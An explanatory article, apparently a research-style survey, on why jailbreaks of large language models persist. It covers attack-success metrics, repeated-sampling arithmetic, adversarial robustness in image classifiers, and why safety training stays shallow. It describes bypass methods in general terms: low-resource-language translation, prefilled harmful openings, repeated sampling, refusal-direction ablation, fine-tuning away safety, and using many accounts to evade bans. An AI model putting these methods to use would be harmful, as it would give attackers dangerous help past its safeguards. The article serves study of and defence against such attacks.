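# Why jailbreaks of large language models are hard to eliminate, and what that implies about AI risk

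## What is a jailbreak, and what would it mean to prevent one?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a large language model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers want them to answer almost everything but refuse a small set of requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a power company's network. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models together with the companies that make them, had jailbroken every model it tried. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

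Whether that is alarming depends on what one wanted from prevention in the first place.

### The model and what surrounds it

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Software randomly draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict an enormous body of text, which includes material on chemistry and computer security.

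Developers then give the model safety training, in which they show it examples of harmful requests paired with refusals and reward the answers that human or automated graders prefer. This makes a refusal by far the most likely continuation after a request for nerve-agent instructions, but it does not necessarily delete the knowledge behind the harmful answer.

A company that offers a model to the public usually adds other protections to its safety training. It writes a system prompt, standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text, which the model gives more weight than what the user types. Safety classifiers, which are either separate models or detectors that read the main model's internal activity, flag harmful requests and answers. Monitors search past conversations for patterns of abuse, and account checks limit who gets access and let the company ban people. These measures and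 safety training together are called the model's safeguards. Companies combine them expecting that each layer will miss some attacks but few attacks will get past every layer, an approach known as defence in depth. The added layers can't protect a model whose weights the developer has published, because anyone who runs it on their own computer can leave them out.

### What counts as a jailbreak

Researchers usually describe a jailbreak as a way of transforming a harmful request. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, formally defines the attacker as turning a request that the model would normally refuse into a different prompt. A human or automated judge then compares the model's answer with the original request. The attack succeeds if the answer fulfils the original intent, so a rude or irrelevant answer does not count.

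The definition depends on what the developer meant the model to refuse, and people can disagree about that. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, after it learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the finding a potential narrow jailbreak, and the company's later tests showed that weaker models could find the same flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, thought the finding was not a jailbreak but "the model working as intended", as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

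Part of the confusion arises because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones slip through. Blocking harmless requests is usually called over-refusal, and Anthropic calls the over-refusal it deliberately builds in a "safety margin". An input that only gets into this margin has bypassed a safeguard without reaching anything dangerous. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the incident blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags routine coding work more often. Every defence involves this tradeoff between blocking attacks and allowing harmless requests. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless. A claim about blocked attacks therefore means little without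 the over-refusal rate.

The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Davies compares it to a recipe. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) required a universal jailbreak to succeed on at least 75% of 72 requests in a domain such as biological or chemical weapons.

Universality matters because serious projects require answers to many questions. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a stricter way to score attacks, in which a request counts as broken only if all k attempts on it succeed. The same arithmetic applies to a series of different questions. If a technique works on each question with probability 0.9, and the outcomes are independent, it works on twenty in a row with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. An attacker who recognises a bad answer can ask again, but novices, who need the help most,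 often can't recognise one.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Prompt injection is a different attack, in which a third party targets the user by planting instructions in text that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email.

Misuse is harm that a person uses an AI system to cause, and jailbreaks matter mainly because they make misuse easier. Misalignment is a mismatch between what the system pursues and what its developer intended, and it can cause harm even if every user is honest.

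### What an attack success rate measures

A test of safeguards needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do, and what resources the attacker has. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a threat model by a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and information. The result of a test is usually an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains the forbidden help.

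The attack success rate counts the requests on which an attacker succeeds, not the individual attempts. An attacker who fails 391 times on a request and succeeds once scores the same as one who succeeds immediately. The rate depends as much on how success is judged as on the number of tries. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models. One attack scored 96.0% when success meant only that the answer contained no stock refusal phrase, but 2.7% when another model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Neither judge is infallible, but a reader who saw only the higher figure would have badly misjudged that attack.

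### Robustness and prevention are different goals

Write f(x) for the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to input x. An ordinary test draws inputs from a typical distribution D and reports an average:

average-case failure = E[f(x)], with x drawn from D

Adversarial robustness is about the worst input an attacker may choose from an allowed set S:

worst-case failure = max f(x), over every x in S

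A model is robust over S if this maximum is zero or, because answers are sampled randomly, below some tiny threshold. Average and worst-case failure can differ greatly. Suppose S holds a million inputs, all equally common in ordinary use, and the model always fails on one of them and never on the others. Its average failure is one in a million, but its worst-case failure is 1. Most users would never see the failure, but an attacker who knows the input can trigger it at will.

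How hard jailbreaks are to prevent depends on which inputs S contains. In research on image classifiers, S is usually the set of pictures that differ from a given one by a tiny amount per pixel. Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreaks have no comparable boundary. A harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the input was, so S has to include any text the model accepts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible inputs of just twenty tokens, and current models accept inputs thousands of times longer. Nobody can test every input in such a set, and several impossibility proofs bear on whether any useful model could be safe on all of them.

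Jailbreak prevention is a more modest goal. The developer only needs the expected cost of getting serious harmful help from a deployed system to exceed what the attackers it worries about can spend. Anthropic's June statement describes roughly this aim. The company wanted jailbreaks of Fable 5 to be either narrow or very expensive to produce, and it added monitoring and kept customer data for 30 days to detect and shut down the ones that worked.

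Three questions follow, and arguments about jailbreaks often slide from one to another:

- Existence: is there any input that gets past the safeguards?
- Findability: can an attacker with a given level of access and skill find it?
- Cost: how much money, time, expertise and risk of exposure does finding it take?

A system can be secure even though a way to bypass it exists. Every online account has a password that opens it, but the account is still secure if guessing the password would take too long. Jailbreaks can be easier to search for than passwords, because a half-helpful answer from a model can show an attacker what to try next, whereas a wrong password reveals nothing about the right one.

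Davies's results follow the same pattern. His team broke every model, so each has at least one jailbreak. Breaking one model took about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, while breaking another, released six months later, took over seven hours. He calls hours of effort a rough metric, and his team consists of specialists, so the figures are little guide to how long a beginner would need. They do show that some breakable models are harder to break than others. Timm and colleagues instead measure cost in money, as roughly the price of one attempt, times the number of candidate jailbreaks an attacker must try, times the attempts needed to test each candidate.

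The importance of a jailbreak depends on how useful the resulting help is, as well as how hard it is to get. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) distinguishes the attack, which is the mechanism, from the risk, which combines the likelihood of a harmful outcome with its severity. A draft severity scale that Anthropic published in July 2026 tries to score something similar for cyberattacks, using four components: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have rated as severe, but the same behaviour would rate zero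 today because every scanner now detects it.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Findability and cost meet in a simple formula. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a one in ten thousand chance of success (p = 0.0001), a tester who makes 100 attempts will most likely see no successes and may well call the model safe. But the chance of at least one success is 9.5% after 1,000 attempts, about 63% after 10,000, and about 95% after 30,000. It rises much faster for a model that is easier to jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success over 392 tries.

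Real models do behave somewhat like this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 undisguised harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The models ran without filters or account checks, so these results are evidence about safety training alone.

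The formula can give a rate that is too high or too low when its assumptions fail. The most common problem is that p varies between requests. If a model always complies with one request in a hundred and never with the rest, its average p is 0.01. The formula then gives an attack success rate of 98% after 392 tries, but the actual rate stays at 1%. Real cases lie between this extreme and a uniform p. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models how p varies across requests and finds that the share of requests with no successful attack after N tries shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on the attack, the model and the judge. With α = 0.4, a value used in one of the paper's simulations, ten times as many tries would cut that share from 37% to about 15%, while the single-p formula would cut it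 to almost nothing. Much of the danger at scale therefore comes from the few requests with the highest p, a point that *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) also makes.

Attempts can also resemble each other, and ten small variations on one idea tend to fail together. Timm and colleagues discount such near-duplicates when they estimate cost. But an attacker who learns from each failure raises p over time and will succeed more often than the formula predicts.

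Bans affect these odds the most. If a company closes an account after five attempts, an attacker with one account and a probability p = 0.0001 of success per attempt has a 0.05% chance of succeeding. More realistically, suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of triggering a ban. The chance of succeeding before the ban is then p / (p + d − pd), or about 1% for d = 0.01. An attacker who can open a hundred such accounts is back to a 63% chance. The price of the jailbreak then depends less on the number of attempts than on what a hundred convincing accounts cost and whether the company can tell that they belong to the same person. Someone running a downloaded model can't be banned and pays only for computing time.

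## Why are image classifiers still not robust after a decade of work?

Researchers had spent nine years trying to make neural networks robust to worst-case inputs before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. They worked mostly on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as "cat" and "truck". The task looks much easier than preventing jailbreaks, because every picture has one right label and the attacker may only make changes too small for a person to care about. Yet the best classifiers still get about a quarter of the attacked pictures wrong on the standard test. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many proposed defences, presented this history as a warning to AI alignment researchers in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He counted over nine thousand papers and said the field had made very limited progress.

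### How a tiny change fools a classifier

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a different answer. They found a barely visible one for every picture they tried. Such changes made AlexNet, a leading classifier at the time, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". They called the altered pictures adversarial examples, and the term now covers any input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong.

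Random noise harms classifiers far less than adversarial changes do. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the classifier still got half of them right, but it got none right after adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large. The adversarial changes also transferred between networks. Digits altered to fool a very simple classifier fooled two larger networks 35.9% and 27.3% of the time, while random noise of the same average size never fooled either. An attacker can therefore prepare an attack on one network and use it on another. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) found single alterations that fool a classifier on most pictures, much as a universal jailbreak works on most requests.

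The first explanation to gain wide attention is simple arithmetic. A picture in CIFAR-10, the standard test set of small photographs in ten categories, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier computes its score for "cat" by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker shifts every number by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. If there are n numbers and the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by ε × m × n. With shifts of 8/255, the usual limit in CIFAR-10 tests, and weights of size 0.01, that comes to

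8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

Each shift is only about 3% of the range from black to full brightness, but all 3,072 shifts push the score the same way. If they went up or down at random, they would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by only ε × m × √n, or about 0.017. The attacker moves the score √n times as far as random shifts typically would, which is about 55 times here and more for larger pictures.

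In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that real networks, though not linear like this, come close because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. If so, an attack that treats a network as linear and changes the picture in one step should usually work. Their one-step attack raised one network's error on handwritten digits to 89.4%. They also pointed out that a large enough network can in principle represent a function that resists such changes, but ordinary training doesn't optimize for one.

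### Two kinds of defence

Adversarial training supplies that reason by training the network on attacked pictures. Madry and colleagues (2017) put it in the form that most later work uses:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum over every allowed δ

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, and f_θ the network with weights θ. The loss L is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The alteration δ may change each number in the picture by at most 8/255. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the most damaging alteration, and the outer minimum is the developer's choice of weights that keep the loss low even under that alteration. In practice, the developer takes a batch of pictures, alters each in small steps that raise the loss, adjusts the weights to do better on the altered pictures, and then repeats the process with a new attack on the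 updated weights.

The search greatly increases the computation needed for training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that with the usual ten-step attack, each training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. One-step versions need less computation but are prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks partway through training. In recent work on this problem, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) avoided the collapse in all four of its runs on CIFAR-10 and got a small network to classify 50.45% of attacked pictures correctly, but a multi-step method did better using several times as much computation.

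Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. The ten-step attack used in training finds a damaging alteration to an image, but not necessarily the worst one. A network that withstands that attack may therefore fail against a stronger one, as many published defences have.

A certified defence does come with a proof. In randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, the defender makes thousands of copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and takes the classifier's most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability of the most common answer, which has to be more than one half. No alteration shorter than

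R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can then change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and an alteration's length is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. The proof works because a short alteration moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so a clear majority can't disappear.

The guarantee holds against every attack, including future ones, apart from a small chance that the defender misjudged p from the random sample. But it covers only alterations shorter than R, which is about 0.58 when σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99. Shifting all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 makes an alteration of length 1.74, about three times that limit. Adding more noise increases R, but the classifier makes more mistakes on noisier pictures. Other methods of proof also reduce accuracy. RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard, includes a network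 that is provably correct on 32.24% of CIFAR-10 test pictures under changes of 8/255, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures is only 44.73%.

### The CIFAR-10 record

RobustBench ranks networks by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly after an attack. It uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that may change each number by up to 8/255. Robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robustness, since a better attack could always lower it. One ordinary network on the list has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0.0% under attack. The best robust accuracy has risen as follows:

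| Year | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by 22 points in the first two years and by only 8 in the next four. Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network still ranked first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the standings in June 2026. A modified version, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% at first, but a stronger attack cut that to 73.10%.

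The leaderboard does not include every result. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reported a network with 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% accuracy on unaltered pictures. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on the same unaltered pictures. Wu, Song and colleagues tested their network with AutoAttack but not with an attack designed for it. On CIFAR-100, a harder test with a hundred categories, the top network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of about 43%.

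### Why do adversarial examples persist?

The linear argument explains why small changes can add up, but not why training against them has worked so poorly. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that classifiers rely on patterns that predict the right category but that a tiny change can reverse. To test this, they altered pictures until a network misclassified them, labelled them with the wrong category the network had chosen, and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network still did well on ordinary pictures, so the alterations must have contained real information about the categories. This would also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar photographs would learn the same fragile patterns. People may be able to recognise some of these patterns. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023)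 averaged the alterations from several networks and found frog shapes.

If fragile patterns carry real information, a network that ignores them will be less accurate on ordinary pictures. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used simple artificial data to show how robustness and accuracy can conflict. If one sturdy feature gives the right answer 95% of the time and hundreds of fragile ones together give it 99% of the time, a classifier that relies on the fragile features will be more accurate until an attacker reverses them all. Then it will nearly always be wrong.

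Real networks do trade accuracy for robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered pictures. But this trade-off can't explain why the record is stuck near 75%. In the table above, both kinds of accuracy rise together. And when Wu and colleagues raised the weight that training gives to robustness, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy also fell slightly, from 71.22% to 70.69%.

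Gilmer and colleagues (2018) and Shafahi and colleagues (2018) proposed a geometric explanation instead. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a classifier that is wrong on a small share of points can have an error close to almost every point. By a known theorem, if points are drawn from a standard normal distribution and the errors have a total probability of 1%, at least 99% of all points lie within a distance of 4.65 from an error, however many dimensions there are. With 3,072 dimensions, a typical point is about 55 from the centre, so 4.65 is a short distance by comparison. Photographs don't follow a normal distribution, though, and people recognise them reliably, so this does not prove that robust image recognition is impossible.

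In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested the geometric view with measurements. They repeatedly started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was over 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat. By one measure, the resulting "cats" varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas real photographs in a category vary along only 10 to 20. The region of images that the network classifies as cats therefore extends in nearly every direction and comes close to any picture, so a small alteration is enough to move a picture into it. Among 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy, as the theory predicts, though this is only a correlation. Nobody yet knows how to train a network whose categories are as narrow as a person's.

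A more hopeful possibility is that the networks have seen too few examples. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved, for simple artificial data, that learning to be robust can take far more examples than learning to be accurate. Wu and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. Their network had a robust accuracy of 56.85% after training on CIFAR-10's real photographs alone, and 73.77% when nine tenths of the training pictures came from an image generator. They used a somewhat weaker attack than AutoAttack for this comparison. Their type of network also needs unusually large amounts of data, so other types might gain less.

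Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more data and larger networks could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted the results with a formula:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E stays the same. The fitted curve therefore levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Even with unlimited training pictures, matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The record network took a little over 10^21 operations, so this estimate extends the trend far beyond the data and could be badly wrong. But if it were a thousand times too high, the same chips would still need three years to match people on this test, which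 uses only thumbnail-sized pictures.

The 90% ceiling was partly due to flaws in the test. Three members of the research team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked pictures that the record network had got wrong. Assuming they would have got all the others right, their average on the full set was 90.46%. The researchers, with some help from GPT-4's answers, judged that 727 of the pictures no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and that some of them clearly showed a different one. Without those 727 pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%. People lead by about 17 points with or without them. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the attacks targeted the network and nobody searched for the changes most likely to fool a person.

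### From pictures to text

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues asked whether language models trained to be helpful and harmless stay that way when an attacker chooses the input. Later that year Zou and colleagues showed that automated attacks developed on freely downloadable models could transfer to commercial chatbots, just as adversarial images transfer between classifiers.

Many chatbots now accept pictures as well as text, so they share the weakness of image classifiers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) discusses earlier tests of whether giving a model more computing time to reason protects it. Attacks through images still succeeded 39% of the time against OpenAI's o1, now an old model, at the longest reasoning time shown.

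An attacker can alter a picture in many tiny steps, such as brightening a pixel very slightly, and use each step to improve the attack. This method doesn't carry over directly to text, because one word can't be changed gradually into another. Text also gives the attacker fewer options to search. In his talk, Carlini compared a picture with a million continuously adjustable numbers to a prompt of perhaps a thousand words, each with about 100,000 possible values, and said that this might make text much easier to defend.

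A jailbreak, by contrast, can be any text, which weakens both kinds of defence. Adversarial training for pictures has a clearly defined set of alterations to search, and a smoothing certificate has a radius that can be compared with the attacker's limit. With text, developers can train a model on jailbreaks they know and others they generate, but a new one may look nothing like them. It's also harder to define failure. An image classifier's output can be checked against the picture's correct label, but no one has a formula that reliably determines whether an answer helps someone build a bomb.

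A company that runs its own language model has a large advantage because it can withhold the weights and limit an attacker's attempts. The CIFAR-10 test gives the attacker a full copy of the network and any number of attempts, which Carlini concedes may be too hard a standard. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore closer to measuring whether a bypass exists than how hard it is to find one in a deployed chatbot.

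Carlini worried most about evaluation. He said he could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, but that he didn't think anyone could do the same for a language model.

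## Why does safety training leave ways to obtain harmful answers?

Safety training mostly changes when a language model uses what it has learned, and leaves the knowledge in place. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) showed that a little more training can undo this change. In a test with 330 harmful requests of 11 kinds, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023, gave harmful answers to 1.5%. After six small updates to its weights, based on 100 examples of harmful answers, it gave harmful answers to 87.9%. A hundred examples are far too few to teach everything those requests asked for, so the model must have learned most of it earlier.

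*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) supports the same conclusion with experiments that suppressed the internal activity associated with refusal, without any retraining. Refusals became less likely, but the probability of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. If safety training had removed the knowledge, the model would have had nothing to reveal once it stopped refusing. Developers can separately try to keep dangerous material out of the training text.

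### Two ways for safety training to fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two failure modes that most later explanations build on. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives usually agree, but an attacker can write an input that makes them conflict, so that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing very unnatural text.

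The conflict is visible in the mathematics of a common training method. OpenAI used a version of it for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The developer gives each answer a score r for quality and safety, and penalises the model for moving away from the probabilities it started with:

maximise: average r − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty, which keeps the model fluent and stops it from chasing high scores with strange text. The model that does best on this objective satisfies

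new odds = old odds × e^(−g/β)

where the odds compare a harmful answer with a refusal, and g is how much higher the refusal scores. If g/β is 10, training makes the harmful answer about 22,000 times less likely relative to the refusal. That is a large reduction, but it never reaches zero, and it multiplies whatever the odds were before. An input that raised the old odds 22,000-fold would cancel it. Real training doesn't reach this ideal solution, and g differs from input to input, so the formula can't predict which jailbreaks will work. It does show why a penalty that protects a model's usefulness also protects some of its willingness to comply.

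Wei and colleagues called the second failure mode mismatched generalisation. The text a model first learns from covers far more languages, subjects and formats than its safety training does. The model can therefore understand some harmful requests but answer them instead of refusing, because its safety training included nothing like them.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023, with 32 harmful requests based on the companies' own red-teaming. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. As one control, they reversed the instructions in an attack that told the model not to refuse. On GPT-4, the original attack worked on 25% of the requests and the reversed version on none. This is causal evidence that the content of the instructions mattered, but the researchers couldn't look inside either model and called their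 confirmation of the two failure modes indirect. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but other kinds of attack still worked.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) provides more recent evidence for mismatched generalisation. It tested three open models on 385 harmful requests in 18 languages. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of the translated requests in the languages with the most training text, and over 70% in those with much less. The other two models showed a similar but weaker pattern. The test counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, so these figures probably overstate how much useful help an attacker would get. All three models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Still, the requests meant the same thing in every language, and safety training evidently carried over less well than the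 ability to respond.

Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, turned the two failure modes into a more formal scheme. They give every possible answer a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and another for harmfulness. Let T be everything covered by the original training text, and let H and M be the helpful and harmful answers among the examples used for safety training. Then:

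- Competing objectives arise in the overlap of H and M, where one answer is both helpful and harmful.
- Mismatched generalisation arises in the part of T that lies outside both H and M.
- A third weakness, lack of robustness, arises inside M wherever the examples are too sparse to teach a reliable refusal.

The third category is the closest to the adversarial examples that fool image classifiers, because the model has learned roughly the right behaviour but a small change to the input still makes it fail. The scheme sorts attacks but doesn't test what causes them. Its boundaries are also less firm than the set notation suggests, because nobody can say exactly where sparse coverage ends and no coverage begins. Many attacks combine several weaknesses.

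### Refusal in the first few words

Both failure modes concern the input. Qi and colleagues studied the output and found that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a model's answer.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tested models that had received no safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. When its answers were made to begin with a stock phrase of refusal, the figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The model had already learned from ordinary writing that text beginning with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore produce refusals just by making their opening words very likely.

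To see whether real safety training takes the shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared models before and after it. They fed both versions the same harmful answers and measured, at each position, how much their probabilities for the next token differed. The measure, called KL divergence, is

KL = Σ P(w) × log(P(w) / Q(w))

where the sum runs over every possible next token w, and P and Q are its probabilities after and before safety training. It is zero when the two versions agree. For both Llama and Gemma, a family of open models from Google, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Further into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model behaved much like the untrained one.

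A simple product shows why this is fragile:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

Suppose safety training cuts the chance of a harmful opening to 0.0001 but leaves the chance that the answer then continues harmfully at 0.9. The chance of a harmful answer is then 0.00009, too low for an ordinary test to detect. But if an answer does open harmfully, for whatever reason, it will probably continue that way. Repeated sampling can produce such an opening by chance, and over 10,000 independent samples, the probability of at least one harmful answer is about 59%. This may partly explain why small open models that almost always refuse at first produce harmful answers to some requests after thousands of tries.

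According to Qi and colleagues, safety training stays shallow because of the examples it uses. People who write example answers for training don't write half a harmful answer and then a refusal. When a model learns from scores on its own answers, it soon starts nearly all its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, so it hardly ever gets a low score for what follows a harmful opening.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason why learning concentrates on the opening of a refusal. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, a training example pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. The first word of a refusal may start at p = 0.02, which gives a push of 0.98. A few words later, the refusal is so predictable that p might be 0.95 and the push only 0.05. Their proof assumes that p gets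 close to 1 at later positions. In the two models they measured, p rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off well below 1, so the theory probably explains only part of the effect.

The measurements of divergence are correlational, so Qi and colleagues ran a causal test by retraining Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training examples, the refusal directly followed the request. In the other half, it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, so that the model learned to break off and refuse. They also included ordinary requests, paired with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve its usefulness. The table gives attack success rates before and after retraining.

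| Test | Original model | After deeper training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for adversarial text | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied settings for random sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's score on a broad test of knowledge went from 46.3% to 46.6%, and its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The depth of the safety training clearly mattered, and changing it did little harm to the model's other abilities. But the automated search still succeeded on almost a fifth of the requests, even though nobody had yet designed an attack specifically for the new model. Retraining on harmful examples could also still undo the model's safety.

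In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues retrained the original model on 100 harmful examples but penalised changes to the first five tokens of its answers. The attack success rate rose to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary retraining. A company that lets customers retrain its models could use this protection, but not for models whose weights it has published.

Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, said in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper safety training is necessary but not sufficient. One reason, according to Lyu and colleagues, is that a model can refuse properly for many words and still switch to a harmful answer if something harmful enters the text later. They conclude that training should teach a model to recover at any point in its answer.

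Recent work still treats shallow refusal as the normal result of safety training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) assumes that an early decision will control the rest of the answer, and has the model write an assessment of the request before deciding whether to help. The effects of training then spread across the assessment and peak around the decision. Outsiders can't easily tell whether refusal is equally shallow in the leading commercial models, because measuring this requires the model's probabilities from both before and after safety training.

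### Recognising harm without refusing

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across that list. Researchers who have a model's weights can strengthen or weaken a direction while the model runs to test whether it causes a behaviour or only accompanies it.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that weakening one direction in the internal activity of the chat models it tested largely disabled refusal, and that strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests. Few attackers can edit a commercial model's internal activity, but every prompt affects it. If refusal depends mainly on one direction, a harmful request worded so that it doesn't activate that direction will get an answer.

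Later experiments found a more complicated structure. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) intervened on three families of open models and found several directions that control refusal independently, as well as cone-shaped regions in which every direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are harmful, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. Joad and colleagues claim that these directions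 can influence refusal, but not that their interventions establish how it normally comes about.

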